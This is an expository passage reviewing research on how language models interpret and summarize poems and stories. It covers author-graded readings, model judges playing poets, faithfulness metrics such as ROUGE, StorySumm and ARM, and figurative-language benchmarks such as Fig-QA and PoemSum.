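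Woon graded seven interpretations excellent and one good, and thought that all eight expressed the poem's symbolic meaning accurately. In the 2023 preprint, Ichien and colleagues also reported that the three poets who wrote seven of the poems found the readings of their own work highly accurate, but they dropped this passage from the 2024 journal version. Those seven poems must include the three by Woon and the three by Holyoak, who knew exactly what he was judging, so only one of the verdicts came from anyone else.

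These grades are much better than GPT-4's grades for summarizing stories, but the tasks were different. A 29-line poem has little plot to get wrong, and GPT-4 didn't have to shorten anything. The researchers asked Woon whether each reading captured the essence of what he saw as the poem's meaning. That wording implies a single meaning, so a reading that gave only his favorite interpretation would have done well.

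Woon complained after the eighth poem that this critic was good on themes and their connections but weak on how a reader feels the poem. He suspected a formula and perhaps an AI program, and compared the readings to a meal that looks right but has no zest. His complaint fits the view that a poem's message is only part of what it conveys. He said the readings were correct as far as the plain features of the poems went, and he didn't complain that the critic had invented anything.

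One exchange suggests that GPT-4 could account for two readings of a poem when someone pointed them out. Holyoak's "A Skimming Stone" uses a stone skipping over water to reflect on life and mortality. The researchers asked whether the speaker was more like the child in the poem or more like the stone. GPT-4 replied that the speaker begins as the child who watches and ends as the stone, and Holyoak confirmed that he had intended this shift. However, the question had supplied both options, which a user asking for a summary doesn't usually do.

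In another experiment in the same paper, Ichien and colleagues translated 55 metaphors from Serbian poems into English and asked GPT-4 and 39 American undergraduates to interpret them. Some of the metaphors were reversed, such as "A butterfly is a man" in place of "A man is a butterfly". The students restored the usual order 50% of the time and GPT-4 56%, mostly for the same metaphors. The judges had instructions not to penalize this, and it is a sensible way to treat an odd sentence in conversation. But if a poet had reversed the comparison on purpose, both the students and GPT-4 would have undone the poet's choice. On this task, at least, GPT-4 replaced strange statements with more reasonable ones only slightly more often than the students did.

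### Modern Chinese poems

Wang, Wong and colleagues published a larger test in March 2026, *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?*, though the model was a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Six professional poets each supplied eight recent poems. The researchers asked GPT-4 about each poem's content, language, imagery, rhetorical techniques, rhythm, defamiliarization (making familiar things strange), thought and emotion, and modernity. Each poet scored the answers about their own poems from 0 (completely at odds with the poet's intentions) to 100 (complete agreement).

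Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4's interpretations match the poets' intentions "in over 73% of the cases". This figure is an average score, not the share of poems interpreted correctly. Averages on the eight aspects ranged from 73.75 out of 100, for the language of poems that draw on ancient Chinese literature, to 88.75, for the rhetorical techniques of those same poems. The average for thought and emotion, the aspect closest to an imposed argument, was about 79.

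A score of 79 doesn't show how many arguments GPT-4 imposed, because a poet might take off 20 points for something it missed or for something it added. The prompt also required the model to name the thought and emotion a poem expresses, even if the poem leaves them open. No human readers answered the same questions, so it is hard to say whether 79 is low.

GPT-4 did worse at choosing the most poetic sentence in each poem. It agreed with the poet on 20 of the 48 poems. In 25 others, the poet thought its choice had some poetic quality, and in the remaining three, none. Wang and colleagues call this result unsatisfactory, but the poems average about 16 lines, so guessing would have matched the poet far less often. Two human readers might also disagree about which sentence is best. The task is somewhat relevant to condensing because a summary that quotes a poem has to choose what to quote.

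According to the analysis, GPT-4 gave fuller and more accurate accounts of poems that had a clear theme or told a story. It recognized comparisons reliably when a word such as "like" marked them, but much less reliably without one. It was weakest on open-ended poems full of unmarked metaphors, where readers most need a careful summary.

### Models that play the poet

Because poets' time is expensive, the same team tried replacing them with *model judges*, language models that score a language model's output. In the March study, model judges working from the poets' scoring rules gave GPT-4's readings far higher marks than the poets did, mostly around 90. In *Poller*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (June 2026) told the judge to act as the poet. They tested this on 40 unpublished poems by five poets. The poets' average scores are identical to those for the 40 more typical poems in the March study,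 so the test reuses those judgments and is not a second test of how well GPT-4 reads poetry.

The researchers collected 37 articles by or about the poets and condensed them into profiles of 1,000 to 2,500 words. Each profile covered the poet's life and views on poetry, and what critics had said about the poet's other work. The judge received the profile, the poem and GPT-4's reading, and had to score the reading as that poet would. The best version of the prompt also made the judge state its role before scoring.

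With this prompt, the judges' average error fell from 14.38 points to 6.13 for GPT-4-Turbo, from 12.61 to 6.69 for DeepSeek-R1, from 11.01 to 6.40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 8.58 to 6.60 for Qwen2.5-Turbo. The profile alone did not explain the improvement, because without the instruction to state a role, it helped GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek-R1 but made the other two judges worse.

The way the paper calculates error makes these gains hard to interpret. For content, GPT-4-Turbo's average score without a profile was 95.25 and the poets' was 80.33, and the reported error is exactly the difference, 14.92. The other errors are also differences between averages over 40 poems, so a judge could do well while disagreeing with the poet about every poem. A judge that gave every reading 79 without looking at it would have an average error of about 1.1 and would beat all four models. The role-play clearly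 made the judges less generous, but finding out whether it helped them tell good readings from bad ones would require comparing scores poem by poem.

Even a judge that passed that test would know only the poet's general outlook, which is what the profiles describe, and the poet may have wanted something else from this poem. Wimsatt and Beardsley made the same objection when they doubted that Donne's interest in astronomy could settle the meaning of one stanza. The poet can also say whether they left a line open, while a model playing the poet can only guess. Anyone who quotes the model's verdict as the poet's view attributes to a living person an opinion they never gave.

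### Newer models and invented allegories

No published study seems to have repeated *Reading Subtext* or the poetry studies with authors judging models from 2025 or 2026. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by a different method. They had a language model write allegories of 27 historical events without naming the events, people or places. The researchers had chosen the meaning of each story in advance, so they didn't need to ask an author what it meant. They asked each model to interpret the stories as a literary critic, a "deep reader" or a historian, and told only the historian to look for historical connections.

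GPT-5 identified the event 62% of the time when prompted to read as a critic, 45% as a deep reader and 93% as a historian. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it 26% of the time as a critic and 63% as a historian, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 45% and 65% of the time. When the researchers also added to the prompt an author's name that suited the story's setting, such as an Indian name for an event in Indian history, GPT-5's success as a deep reader rose from 45% to 57%.

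The models' readings of a story therefore depended heavily on how the researchers framed the request. We can't tell from the scores which framing produced the best reading. A model that read a story as a general tale about power and betrayal would have failed, although many teachers would accept that answer. And since every story in the test was an allegory of a real event, a model that assumed this of any story would have lost no points. To measure whether models impose arguments, the researchers would have needed to include stories that weren't based on real events.

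A second experiment in the paper comes closer to doing that. In a game called The Aesopian Author, a model writes up to ten stories about a banned topic under censorship. A story succeeds if a "critic" detects the topic and an "inquisitor" reads the story as praise of something the state approves of. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both readers. For comparison, one author had instructions to write only about the approved topic. The critic still found the banned topic in about 7% of that author's stories, based on average counts over 20 games. This is a rough estimate of how often a model finds a hidden message that the writer was not told to include, though the game encouraged the critic to look for one.

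Information about the author also affected the inquisitor. GPT-5 was the most successful author overall, with an average of 2.2 successes in ten attempts, but it had none when the inquisitor's file described the author as an opponent of the state. Its few successes came from texts that weren't stories, such as neutral manuals for a society that was abolishing personal identity. The critic read the manuals as a protest against the loss of individuality, and it was right that GPT-5 had been trying to hide something. But it also claimed that the state was forcing the author to write sterile manuals to silence a subversive voice, though it had only the texts and no information about the author's life.

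## Faithfulness metrics and claims that readers dispute

Authors rarely have time to check every summary of their work, so researchers who evaluate many summaries mostly rely on automatic scores or on paid readers who label each claim as supported or unsupported by the source. Both methods work for checking a date in a news summary, but they work less well for a claim about a metaphor, because careful readers can disagree about whether the text supports it.

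### How the main metrics work

Faithfulness metrics can go wrong on figurative lines such as Romeo's "Juliet is the sun." "Romeo finds Juliet beautiful" is a reasonable but incomplete summary of that line, while "Juliet is the moon" is a bad one.

ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text, usually a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. If the reference is Romeo's line "Juliet is the sun," the summary "Juliet is the moon" matches three of the four words and two of the three pairs, so it scores 0.75 on ROUGE-1 and 0.67 on ROUGE-2. "Romeo finds Juliet beautiful" matches only the name and scores 0.25 and 0.

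In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah and colleagues asked writers to rate summaries of their own stories. They used each story as the reference text for ROUGE, so copying from the story raised a summary's score. The longest passage that a GPT-4 summary copied word for word averaged almost six words, and none of the summaries put copied wording in quotation marks. Some writers thought this bordered on plagiarism.

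BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that depends partly on the surrounding words. The metric then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Beautiful" can get some credit for its similarity to "sun", but "moon" would probably get more, because people use "sun" and "moon" in similar sentences. *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR* (Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha, 2026) illustrates the wider problem with Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", where the bird's one word, "Nevermore", changes meaning from stanza to stanza. Embeddings can pick up some of that change, but they still reflect how people use words, and a high similarity doesn't show that a reading is justified.

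Entailment checks ask a more relevant question, which is whether the source supports a particular claim. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used one to score 1,800 model summaries of clinical trials:

1. A small model received the trial record as a premise and one sentence of the summary as a hypothesis.
2. It estimated the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis.
3. The summary's score was the share of its sentences with a probability above 0.5.

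AlignScore and MiniCheck are metrics of this general type. AlignScore uses a model trained on several related tasks to judge whether one text is consistent with another, while MiniCheck compares each claim in a summary with passages from the source. A checker that took "Juliet is the sun" literally would accept a summary saying that Juliet is a star and reject one saying that she is beautiful. A checker that recognizes the metaphor can avoid this mistake, but it must then judge how much the metaphor implies, and philosophers haven't agreed on that.

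When a model judges a summary against its source, the verdict depends heavily on the model's instructions. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) accepts a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and instructs the judge to reject the sentence when in doubt. Guidelines for human raters can be looser. Those in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) accept claims that the source has "heavily implied", and those in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) let raters rely on general knowledge that the source takes for granted. "Romeo finds Juliet beautiful" would probably fail under the strict prompt and pass under "heavily implied". The strict prompt allows only a 0 or a 1, and although the human guidelines use five-point scales, a middle score means that a summary is partly inaccurate, not that readers could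 reasonably disagree about it.

### How well the scores match people's judgments

In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah and colleagues compared the automatic scores with the writers' ratings. A correlation of 1 means a score rose and fell exactly in line with the ratings, and 0 means no linear relationship. Asterisks mark correlations statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Automatic score | Correlation with faithfulness ratings | Correlation with analysis ratings |
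|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.37* | 0.21* |
| UniEval | 0.32* | – |
| FABLES | 0.29* | – |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.28* | −0.01 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.27* | 0.16 |
| MiniCheck | 0.20* | – |
| Claude as judge | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| AlignScore | −0.04 | – |

UniEval is another trained evaluation model, and FABLES uses one language model to split a summary into claims and a second to check them. The best of these scores, GPT-4's, accounts for about 14% of the variation in the writers' faithfulness ratings. FABLES gave all three models' summaries an average of 0.99 out of 1, although the writers rated GPT-4's summaries 3.12 out of 4 for faithfulness and Llama's 1.92.

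Claude, the most lenient judge, gave 85% of the summaries the top mark for faithfulness, while the writers gave it to 27%. For analysis, Claude gave 85% the top mark and the writers gave it to 39%. GPT-4 overrated faithfulness only in its own summaries, giving 64% of them the top mark, compared with the writers' 44%. The analysis scores are more relevant to imposed arguments, because that is where writers penalized unsupported themes. Only GPT-4's analysis scores correlated significantly with the writers' scores.

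Those judges date from early 2024, and newer ones are better at straightforward cases. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labeled 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries. GPT-5 wrote some of the summaries, and many of the source passages were news reports. They measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful sentences and on unfaithful ones, so guessing gets 50%. On sentences with a clear label, GPT-5 reached 82.5% and a version of MiniCheck reached 60.8%.

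The study also had two labels for unclear cases, and the judges recognized few of either. *Ambiguous* sentences are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. *Out-dependent* sentences follow from the source only with the help of outside knowledge. In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. The jacket is a symbol with a fixed meaning that anyone can look up, whereas no reference page could confirm that Blake's rose represents innocence. About 9% of the sentences were out-dependent, and the judges usually labeled them faithful.

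Ding and colleagues treated quotations and citations with a clear source as reliable, so a summary could state their content with confidence. If an article quotes a named economist who predicts a recession, a summary could apparently report the recession as a fact, which is attribution drift, and still count as faithful under this benchmark. The rule for anonymous sources was stricter, and a summary that dropped the uncertainty counted as unsupported.

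### StorySumm

News passages contain few unreliable narrators or double meanings. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tests summaries of fiction, using 32 short stories by amateur writers from two Reddit forums. Three models from the GPT and Claude families summarized each story, producing 96 summaries. The newest models were GPT-4 and Claude 3.

The share of summaries labeled faithful depended on who checked them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labeled 97% faithful, compared with 64% for freelancers from Upwork and 45% for the researchers. Three Upwork freelancers who checked the summaries sentence by sentence agreed with each other almost perfectly but missed many errors. The researchers had agreed on only 46% of their own labels before discussing them. After they combined the errors from the sentence-by-sentence check, their own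 reading and a check in which GPT-4 suggested possible mistakes, only 37.5% of the summaries counted as faithful.

One error the freelancers missed involves a double meaning. A narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, she says yes, and he thinks, "Her heart was mine." The summary describes someone who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, but by the end of the story the narrator has killed the woman and cut out her heart to eat it. A checker that compared the summary with that one sentence would find good support for the romantic reading. Eco's rule was meant for cases like this, where a later passage rules out an interpretation of an earlier one.

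In another story, the narrator talks to a dead mother at her grave. The narrator first remembers a sweet woman with a witty sense of humor, but then the mother's voice shouts abuse, and the narrator replies that at least she can't hurt anyone now. All three models' summaries left out the cruelty. One praised the mother's wit, and the other two described the narrator taking comfort from her voice. All three imposed a framing by turning the scene into a conventional story about grief, even though none included a moral.

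No automatic method reached 70% balanced accuracy on StorySumm. The share of summaries rated faithful ranged from 18% with MiniCheck to 97% with Mixtral, an open-weight language model, so a researcher's choice of metric could make the same summaries look mostly faithful or mostly unfaithful. Measured against the combined labels, MiniCheck accepted only 14% of the faithful summaries, and its balanced accuracy of 47% was slightly worse than guessing.

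Subbiah and colleagues told annotators to ignore "commentary", meaning sentences that interpret the story's themes, and gave the example of a sentence about the enduring bonds of friendship. A summary with an invented moral could therefore count as completely faithful. The team also removed stories that were too ambiguous for its members to agree on, so the dataset contains less ambiguity than the forums did.

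### The spinning top and the aliens

The film *Inception* ends with a spinning top. If the top falls, the main character is back in the real world, but the film cuts to the credits before showing whether it does. A summary that says the top is about to fall is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, named after this scene, returns to the StorySumm summaries to study claims that readers dispute.

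Its main example is a story about an abduction. The summary says that aliens take the narrator, while the story mentions only "strange" figures. Many readers accept "aliens" as a reasonable inference, and others point out that the story never uses the word. Two of the researchers read through disagreements like this and found four types of ambiguity in the summaries:

- *Wording*: the summary uses a word whose meaning only partly overlaps with the story's wording.
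- *Detail*: the summary adds a small, plausible detail that the story doesn't state.
- *Causation*: the summary leaves out a step in how one event led to another.
- *Explicit*: the summary states something that the story only implies or deliberately leaves open.

Wording was the most common type of disputed claim and Explicit the rarest. Most of the disputed claims came from loose paraphrasing. The Explicit type is the closest to interpretive closure, so its rarity counts against the idea that models mainly fail by resolving what writers left open. The researchers also thought that Explicit claims could be acceptable in a summary meant to interpret the story, whereas the other three types are always faults.

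Annotators disagreed about human summaries about as much as they did about model summaries. Three computer science graduate students, whom the researchers trusted not to use a language model, each summarized five of the stories. Three annotators then judged whether each of the 108 claims in these summaries was faithful. All three gave the same answer for 76% of the human claims and 73% of the model claims, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

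These results limit the case against models, because people's summaries of fiction were about as disputable. But the comparison measured agreement between readers, not how often a summary went beyond its source. If all three readers accept a sentimental reading, the claim counts as agreed, and the annotators of the grave story might easily have accepted one. The human summarizers were not literary specialists. The sample was also small, so there could be a real difference, in either direction, that didn't reach significance.

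The finding about the Explicit type has a more serious limitation. The researchers labelled each claim supported, unsupported, ambiguous or "N/A". They used "N/A" for commentary such as "this is a story about love and how it overcomes obstacles", and mostly left those claims out of the analysis. A thesis about the whole story would normally appear in this kind of commentary. "The poem is a warning to young readers", for example, would be labelled N/A and so could never count as an Explicit claim. StorySumm had also already excluded its most ambiguous stories, so the summaries had fewer deliberately open questions to resolve.

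### Measuring ambiguity by rewriting

The same paper proposes a score called the Ambiguity Rewrite Metric, or ARM. The reasoning is that if a claim is clear and accurate, an editor has no reason to change it. A language model M reads the story, the summary and one claim *s*, and returns a rewritten claim *r*, with an optional explanation *E* of what it changed:

> M(*s*) = (*r*, *E*)
>
> ARM(*s*) = 1 if *r* = *s*, and 0 otherwise

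A score of 1 means the claim needed no change. The edit distance and the number of separate points in the explanation measure how much the model found to fix. The edit distance is the fewest words one must insert, delete or replace to turn *s* into *r*. In a simplified version of the abduction example, the model changes "Aliens abduct the narrator" to "Strange figures abduct the narrator". ARM is 0, and the edit distance is 2, for one replaced word and one inserted word.

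To test whether these four types of ambiguity cause disagreement, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet add them to clear claims and remove them from ambiguous ones. All three annotators agreed on 27% of the ambiguous versions and 56% of the clear versions. The researchers attribute the low agreement on the clear versions mainly to annotators' mistakes.

The rewrites had a similar effect on the original summaries:

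| | Original claims | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agreed on the label | 36% | 57% |
| At least two annotators called the claim faithful | 20% | 89% |
| Annotators preferred this version | 23% | 77% |

ARM was less good at finding the disputed claims. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reached 69% balanced accuracy against the researchers' own labels, compared with 66% when they gave Claude a few examples and asked whether each claim was objective. This simpler prompt had a higher F1 score, 0.62 against 0.53. One likely reason is that ARM flagged many claims that weren't disputed. In that test, Claude rewrote 341 claims in a dataset of 568 sentences.

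Higher agreement is also an imperfect goal for summaries of literature. Replacing "aliens" with "strange figures" keeps the story's uncertainty and loses little. But a writer may expect nearly every reader to infer something the text never states, as when a referee praises only a candidate's handwriting. Removing that inference from a summary would produce perfect agreement but leave out the writer's main point.

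The rewriting prompt also includes an instruction to leave commentary unchanged, so "The poem is a warning to young readers" would score 1 on ARM, the same as an accurate sentence.

### Ambiguous summaries of meetings

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, apply the word "ambiguous" to the summary instead of the source. They call a summary ambiguous if, in the context of the source, it has several correct interpretations that lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness. One summary says that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". It is unfaithful to the article if it means that Trump commented on both subjects, but faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change.

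Professional linguists applied the definition to 770 sentences from summaries of meetings and found 131 ambiguous ones, or 17%. Ding and colleagues had found fewer than 1%. Differences in definition probably explain much of the gap. The linguists' list of 16 types included inferences that can't be traced directly to the source, and Ding and colleagues had other labels for many of those.

To detect such sentences automatically, Koupaee and colleagues had two copies of a Llama 3 model argue that a summary was faithful and two argue that it was not, for up to three rounds. A model then read the arguments and called the summary ambiguous if both sides had made sound ones. This method reached 71% balanced accuracy. Asking the model for a verdict 41 times and looking for a nearly even split was simpler but reached only 52%, barely better than guessing, perhaps because a model can give the same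 answer every time to a question that divides human readers.

Koupaee and colleagues recommend setting ambiguous cases aside before measuring faithfulness, and doing so brought judges closer to the human labels. That makes sense for meetings, where an unclear sentence is usually an accident. For a story with a deliberately open ending, it could remove the sentences that most need checking. The definition of ambiguity would also miss a common kind of interpretive closure, in which a summary clearly states something the story never settles, such as "The ghosts are real."

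### A checklist for certainty and attribution

A single verdict on faithfulness doesn't show what went wrong. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a checklist of 30 questions about a summary. A judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. The method averages the scores within five groups of questions. A small neural network trained on human-labeled summaries then turns the averages into a final verdict.

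About a third of the questions are about certainty, such as whether the summary leaves out words like "may" and "suggests" or presents a preliminary finding as an established fact. Several others are about whether the summary attributes an opinion or action to someone when the source doesn't. These questions cover two of the four kinds of change in the bullet list about "The Sick Rose". A summary that says "Blake argues" should score badly on attribution, and one that adds "inevitably" should score badly on certainty.

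The checklist has no question about whether the source allows other readings. "The rose represents innocence" might fail the question about claims without explicit support, but so would every other interpretation, even one that the summary credited to some readers. The questions also overlap, and two of them are identical. Sheth and colleagues tested the method on news summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, but not on literature. With a large Qwen model as the judge, it averaged 75% balanced accuracy on news summaries in eight languages other than English, three points above the next best method. Someone using it on literature would learn more from the individual answers than from the final verdict, because averaging can hide a single serious failure.

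### Counting concepts

Perez and colleagues propose a method that depends on human interpretation from the start, the Inductive Conceptual Rating (ICR). Researchers first read all the source material and agree on its themes. They then list the concepts in their own summary and in the model's, note which ones match, and calculate

> ICR = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

TP (true positives) counts the concepts that appear in both summaries, FP (false positives) those that appear only in the model's, and FN (false negatives) those the model missed. TN (true negatives) counts concepts that are correctly absent and is often zero. In the paper's example, a summary of a text about climate change includes three of the four expected concepts, misses one, and wrongly adds that carbon taxes are universal. Its ICR is 3/5, or 0.6. Perez and colleagues interpret this as 60% of the model's concepts matching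 the human ones, but three of the model's four concepts matched, which is 75%. The score of 0.6 combines omissions with additions, and reporting the additions separately would be more useful for imposed arguments.

The researchers tested the metric, ICR, on five sets of 50 to 800 workplace survey comments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro, both now old, were asked to find three themes in each set. Their summaries had ICR scores of 0.35 to 0.76, while human summaries scored 0.86 to 1.00. On the set of 100 comments, Sonnet had similarity scores of about 0.9 but an ICR of only 0.35, so a summary can closely resemble its source in wording and still miss what the researchers took it to mean. The comparison with people is less convincing, because the human summaries came from the same analysis that set the standard.

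Unlike ARM, ICR would penalize an invented moral, since it counts every added concept. But ICR has only one human baseline, so if the researchers agreed that "The Sick Rose" is about sexual guilt, a summary that also mentioned innocence and experience would lose points for it. For an ambiguous text, the baseline would have to list several readings and include the fact that the text is ambiguous between them.

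### Testing whether a summary keeps an ambiguity

Another approach is to compare how readers interpret a story with how other readers interpret its summary. If the story's readers disagree about it, a summary that keeps the ambiguity should leave its readers divided in a similar way.

Henry James's novella *The Turn of the Screw* (1898) is a natural test case. A governess believes that two dead servants are haunting the children in her care, and readers have long disagreed about whether the ghosts are real or she is deluded. In a hypothetical experiment, one group reads the novella, a second reads summary A, and a third reads summary B. Summary A says that a governess fights to protect two children from ghosts. Summary B says that a governess becomes convinced that ghosts are threatening two children. All three groups then answer the same question about the ghosts.

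| | Ghosts are real | Governess is deluded | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the novella | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Readers of summary A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Readers of summary B | 50% | 35% | 15% |

The *total variation distance* between two groups is found by taking the difference between the shares of each group that gave a particular answer, adding up the sizes of these differences across all answers, and halving the total. It runs from 0, when every answer has the same share in both groups, to 1, when the groups have no answers in common.

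> Summary A: ½ × (0.35 + 0.30 + 0.05) = 0.35
>
> Summary B: ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.05

In other words, 35% of summary A's readers would have to change their answers to match the novella's readers, but only 5% of summary B's would. Summary A stated the governess's belief as fact, which is attribution drift, and most of its readers accepted it. An entailment check might well pass the summary, because the governess, who narrates most of the novella, says she saw the ghosts.

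A distance of 0.05 means little without a noise baseline, because two groups who read the same novella would give slightly different answers by chance. With 100 people in each group and the split above, that distance would average about 0.08, so summary B would be indistinguishable from the novella. With 20 people in each group, the average would be about 0.17, and only a large distortion like summary A's would stand out. Researchers can estimate this baseline by giving the novella to a second group, or by repeatedly shuffling answers between two groups and measuring the distance each time.

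The test also needs a coverage score, because a summary can preserve uncertainty by saying almost nothing. People who received an empty summary would have to guess, and their guesses could happen to split 45/40/15. Ordinary faithfulness scores have a similar weakness, since a summary without claims contains no false ones. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that longer responses tended to score lower for faithfulness, and combined faithfulness with a score for completeness. Researchers could ask the summary's readers plain factual questions, such as how many children the governess looks after and what happens to the boy. A summary would pass only if its readers could answer most of these and their answers about the ghosts were close to those of the novella's readers.

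Even with both additions, the test could penalize a good summary. Suppose summary C states that the novella never settles whether the ghosts exist, and all its readers answer "undecided". Their distance from the novella's readers would be 0.85, far worse than summary A's, although summary C is accurate and gives its readers more information about the ambiguity. Adding a second question about which readings the story allows would correct this. Readers of summary C would name both, while many readers of summary A would probably name only one.

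The readers should be people, at least until someone shows that models disagree in the same way people do, because 41 answers from one model were little help in finding ambiguous sentences. They should also be unfamiliar with the novella, because anyone who remembers the debate about it can answer without relying on the summary.

The researchers still have to know which question to ask. If a summary left the ghosts uncertain but added that James wrote the story to condemn strict Victorian parenting, its readers could still answer questions about the ghosts the same way the novella's readers do. To find that addition, someone would also have to list the summary's claims about theme and purpose, which StorySumm and ARM leave out, and look for support for each in the text.

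## Benchmarks of literary and figurative interpretation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers who build one for literary or figurative interpretation decide in advance what a good answer contains, which is easier than checking every claim in a summary. That decision also determines the score a model gets for giving one confident reading of a text open to several, so the same answer can earn full marks on one benchmark and none on another.

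### Two meanings to choose from

Fig-QA, an early large benchmark of this kind, accepts only one reading of each sentence. For *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to write pairs of figurative sentences with opposite meanings, and kept 10,256 sentences. "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" means that she is committed, and the same sentence with "plywood" means that she isn't. A model gets one sentence and both interpretations, and has to pick the interpretation that matches the sentence.

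The GPT models in the study did not write an answer. The researchers joined the figurative sentence *x* to each interpretation, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and measured how probable the model found each combination:

> P(*y*₁ | *x*) = P(*x*, *y*₁) / (P(*x*, *y*₁) + P(*x*, *y*₂))

If *y*₁ is the correct interpretation, the model's answer counts as correct when this value is above 0.5. The largest GPT-3 model scored 68% without training on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa, a smaller model, reached 90% after training on Fig-QA examples, and ten human volunteers averaged 94%.

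The models often chose whichever interpretation was more probable on its own, regardless of the figurative sentence. For untrained GPT-3, an interpretation's probability with the sentence correlated at 0.74 with its probability without it. The models therefore gave both sentences in many pairs the same meaning. When a model does this with the oak and plywood pair, its answer reflects what people usually say about commitment. This is a small example of an imposed argument, which the paired design is good at exposing.

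Liu and colleagues chose opposite meanings partly to avoid ambiguity about the right answer, and they acknowledge that this leaves out other readings. In one item, "He hustles like he's a billionaire's son" means that he doesn't hustle at all, but they point out that it could also mean that he uses his father's contacts to make money. A model would have no way to give that second reading.

The researchers also had GPT-3 write four interpretations of each metaphor in a tenth of the test set, and three of them marked the results. They accepted any valid reading, even if the worker who wrote the metaphor hadn't intended it. About 51% of the interpretations were correct, counting those that repeated the metaphor as wrong. For 38% of the metaphors, some of the four interpretations contradicted each other, but a user who asks only once would see just one of them. The researchers also left out metaphors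 that were ambiguous without context, for which a good answer might have named two readings.

### What a high score on metaphors can mean

Newer models do better on such tests, but Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, doubt that the scores reflect an understanding of metaphor. They tested seven open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families on five datasets, including Fig-QA. Each item had two sentences, and the model had to say whether the second followed from the first. The researchers then used another model, Command R+, to rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language, and ran the test again. If metaphor made the items hard, the literal versions should have been easier.

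The rewritten items were harder for the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose accuracy fell from 95% to 89% on the Figurative-NLI dataset and from 85% to 81% on Fig-QA. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this to surface features. In many of the original items the two sentences are nearly identical, because the dataset builders made one from the other by swapping a word. In Figurative-NLI, turning one sentence into the other took an average of six single-character changes before the rewriting and 24 after it, and the rewritten sentences were slightly longer. The researchers conclude that overlapping wording and sentence length affect the scores more than metaphor does.

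Some of their results fit this explanation poorly. All four smaller models did better on the literal version of Fig-QA than on the original. Qwen2.5-72B also scored 90% on Meta4XNLI, which had more natural text, the longest sentences and the least overlap of the five datasets. Some of the rewritten sentences also changed the meaning. One turned a fashion house's "muse" into someone who "worked as a model", which made the original answer incorrect. The study gives good reason to distrust high scores on items made by swapping words, but it doesn't establish how the models reached their answers.

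One Fig-QA item has a different problem, which is that its answer key seems to overstate the metaphor. According to the key, "Her mind is a steel trap" implies "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant." Qwen2.5-72B gave the same answer. When the first sentence was changed to "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory", the model answered that the second no longer followed, and the researchers counted this as an error. The model's answer seems right, since someone with an excellent memory can still forget things. The key turns a loose image into an absolute claim, as the word "inevitably" did with "The Sick Rose". A model trained on many such items would learn to make interpretations more certain than the text supports.

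### PoemSum and the poet's message

PoemSum is the benchmark closest to condensing a poem. To build it, Mahbub, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Essence of Poetry*, paired 3,011 English poems by 930 poets with summaries from the website Poem Analysis. The poems average 209 words and the summaries 141. The paper describes the task as finding "the actual intent and message of the poet", which assumes that every poem has one. Its introduction says that literature can be interpreted in many ways, but each poem in the dataset has only one reference summary.

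The researchers also discarded summaries that restated the lines in simple language without analyzing them. This rule would have excluded the plain description of "The Sick Rose" but probably not the bullet list about sexual shame.

In practice, the reference summaries don't always state a message. The summary of Shelley's "Ozymandias" retells the traveler's story, identifies the statue as Ramses II, and states no moral about pride or power. The summary of Randall Jarrell's "The Death of the Ball Turret Gunner" includes more interpretation. The speaker, a dead airman, says that he fell from his mother's sleep "into the State", which the summary explains as a new and more violent understanding of life. The capital letter also suggests the government that sent him to war, but the summary doesn't mention this. Because scores depend on similarity to the reference, a model's summary would gain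 nothing by including the political reading.

Mahbub and colleagues trained four models on 80% of the pairs and tested them on 10%. All four are far smaller and older than current assistants. T5 did best, with 45.0 on ROUGE-1, 26.0 on ROUGE-2 and 86.0 on BERTScore, all out of 100. A version of mT5 already trained to summarize news did worst, with 35.0, 14.3 and 83.3. The two models' BERTScores differ by less than three points, even though mT5's summaries shared just over half as many word pairs with the references.

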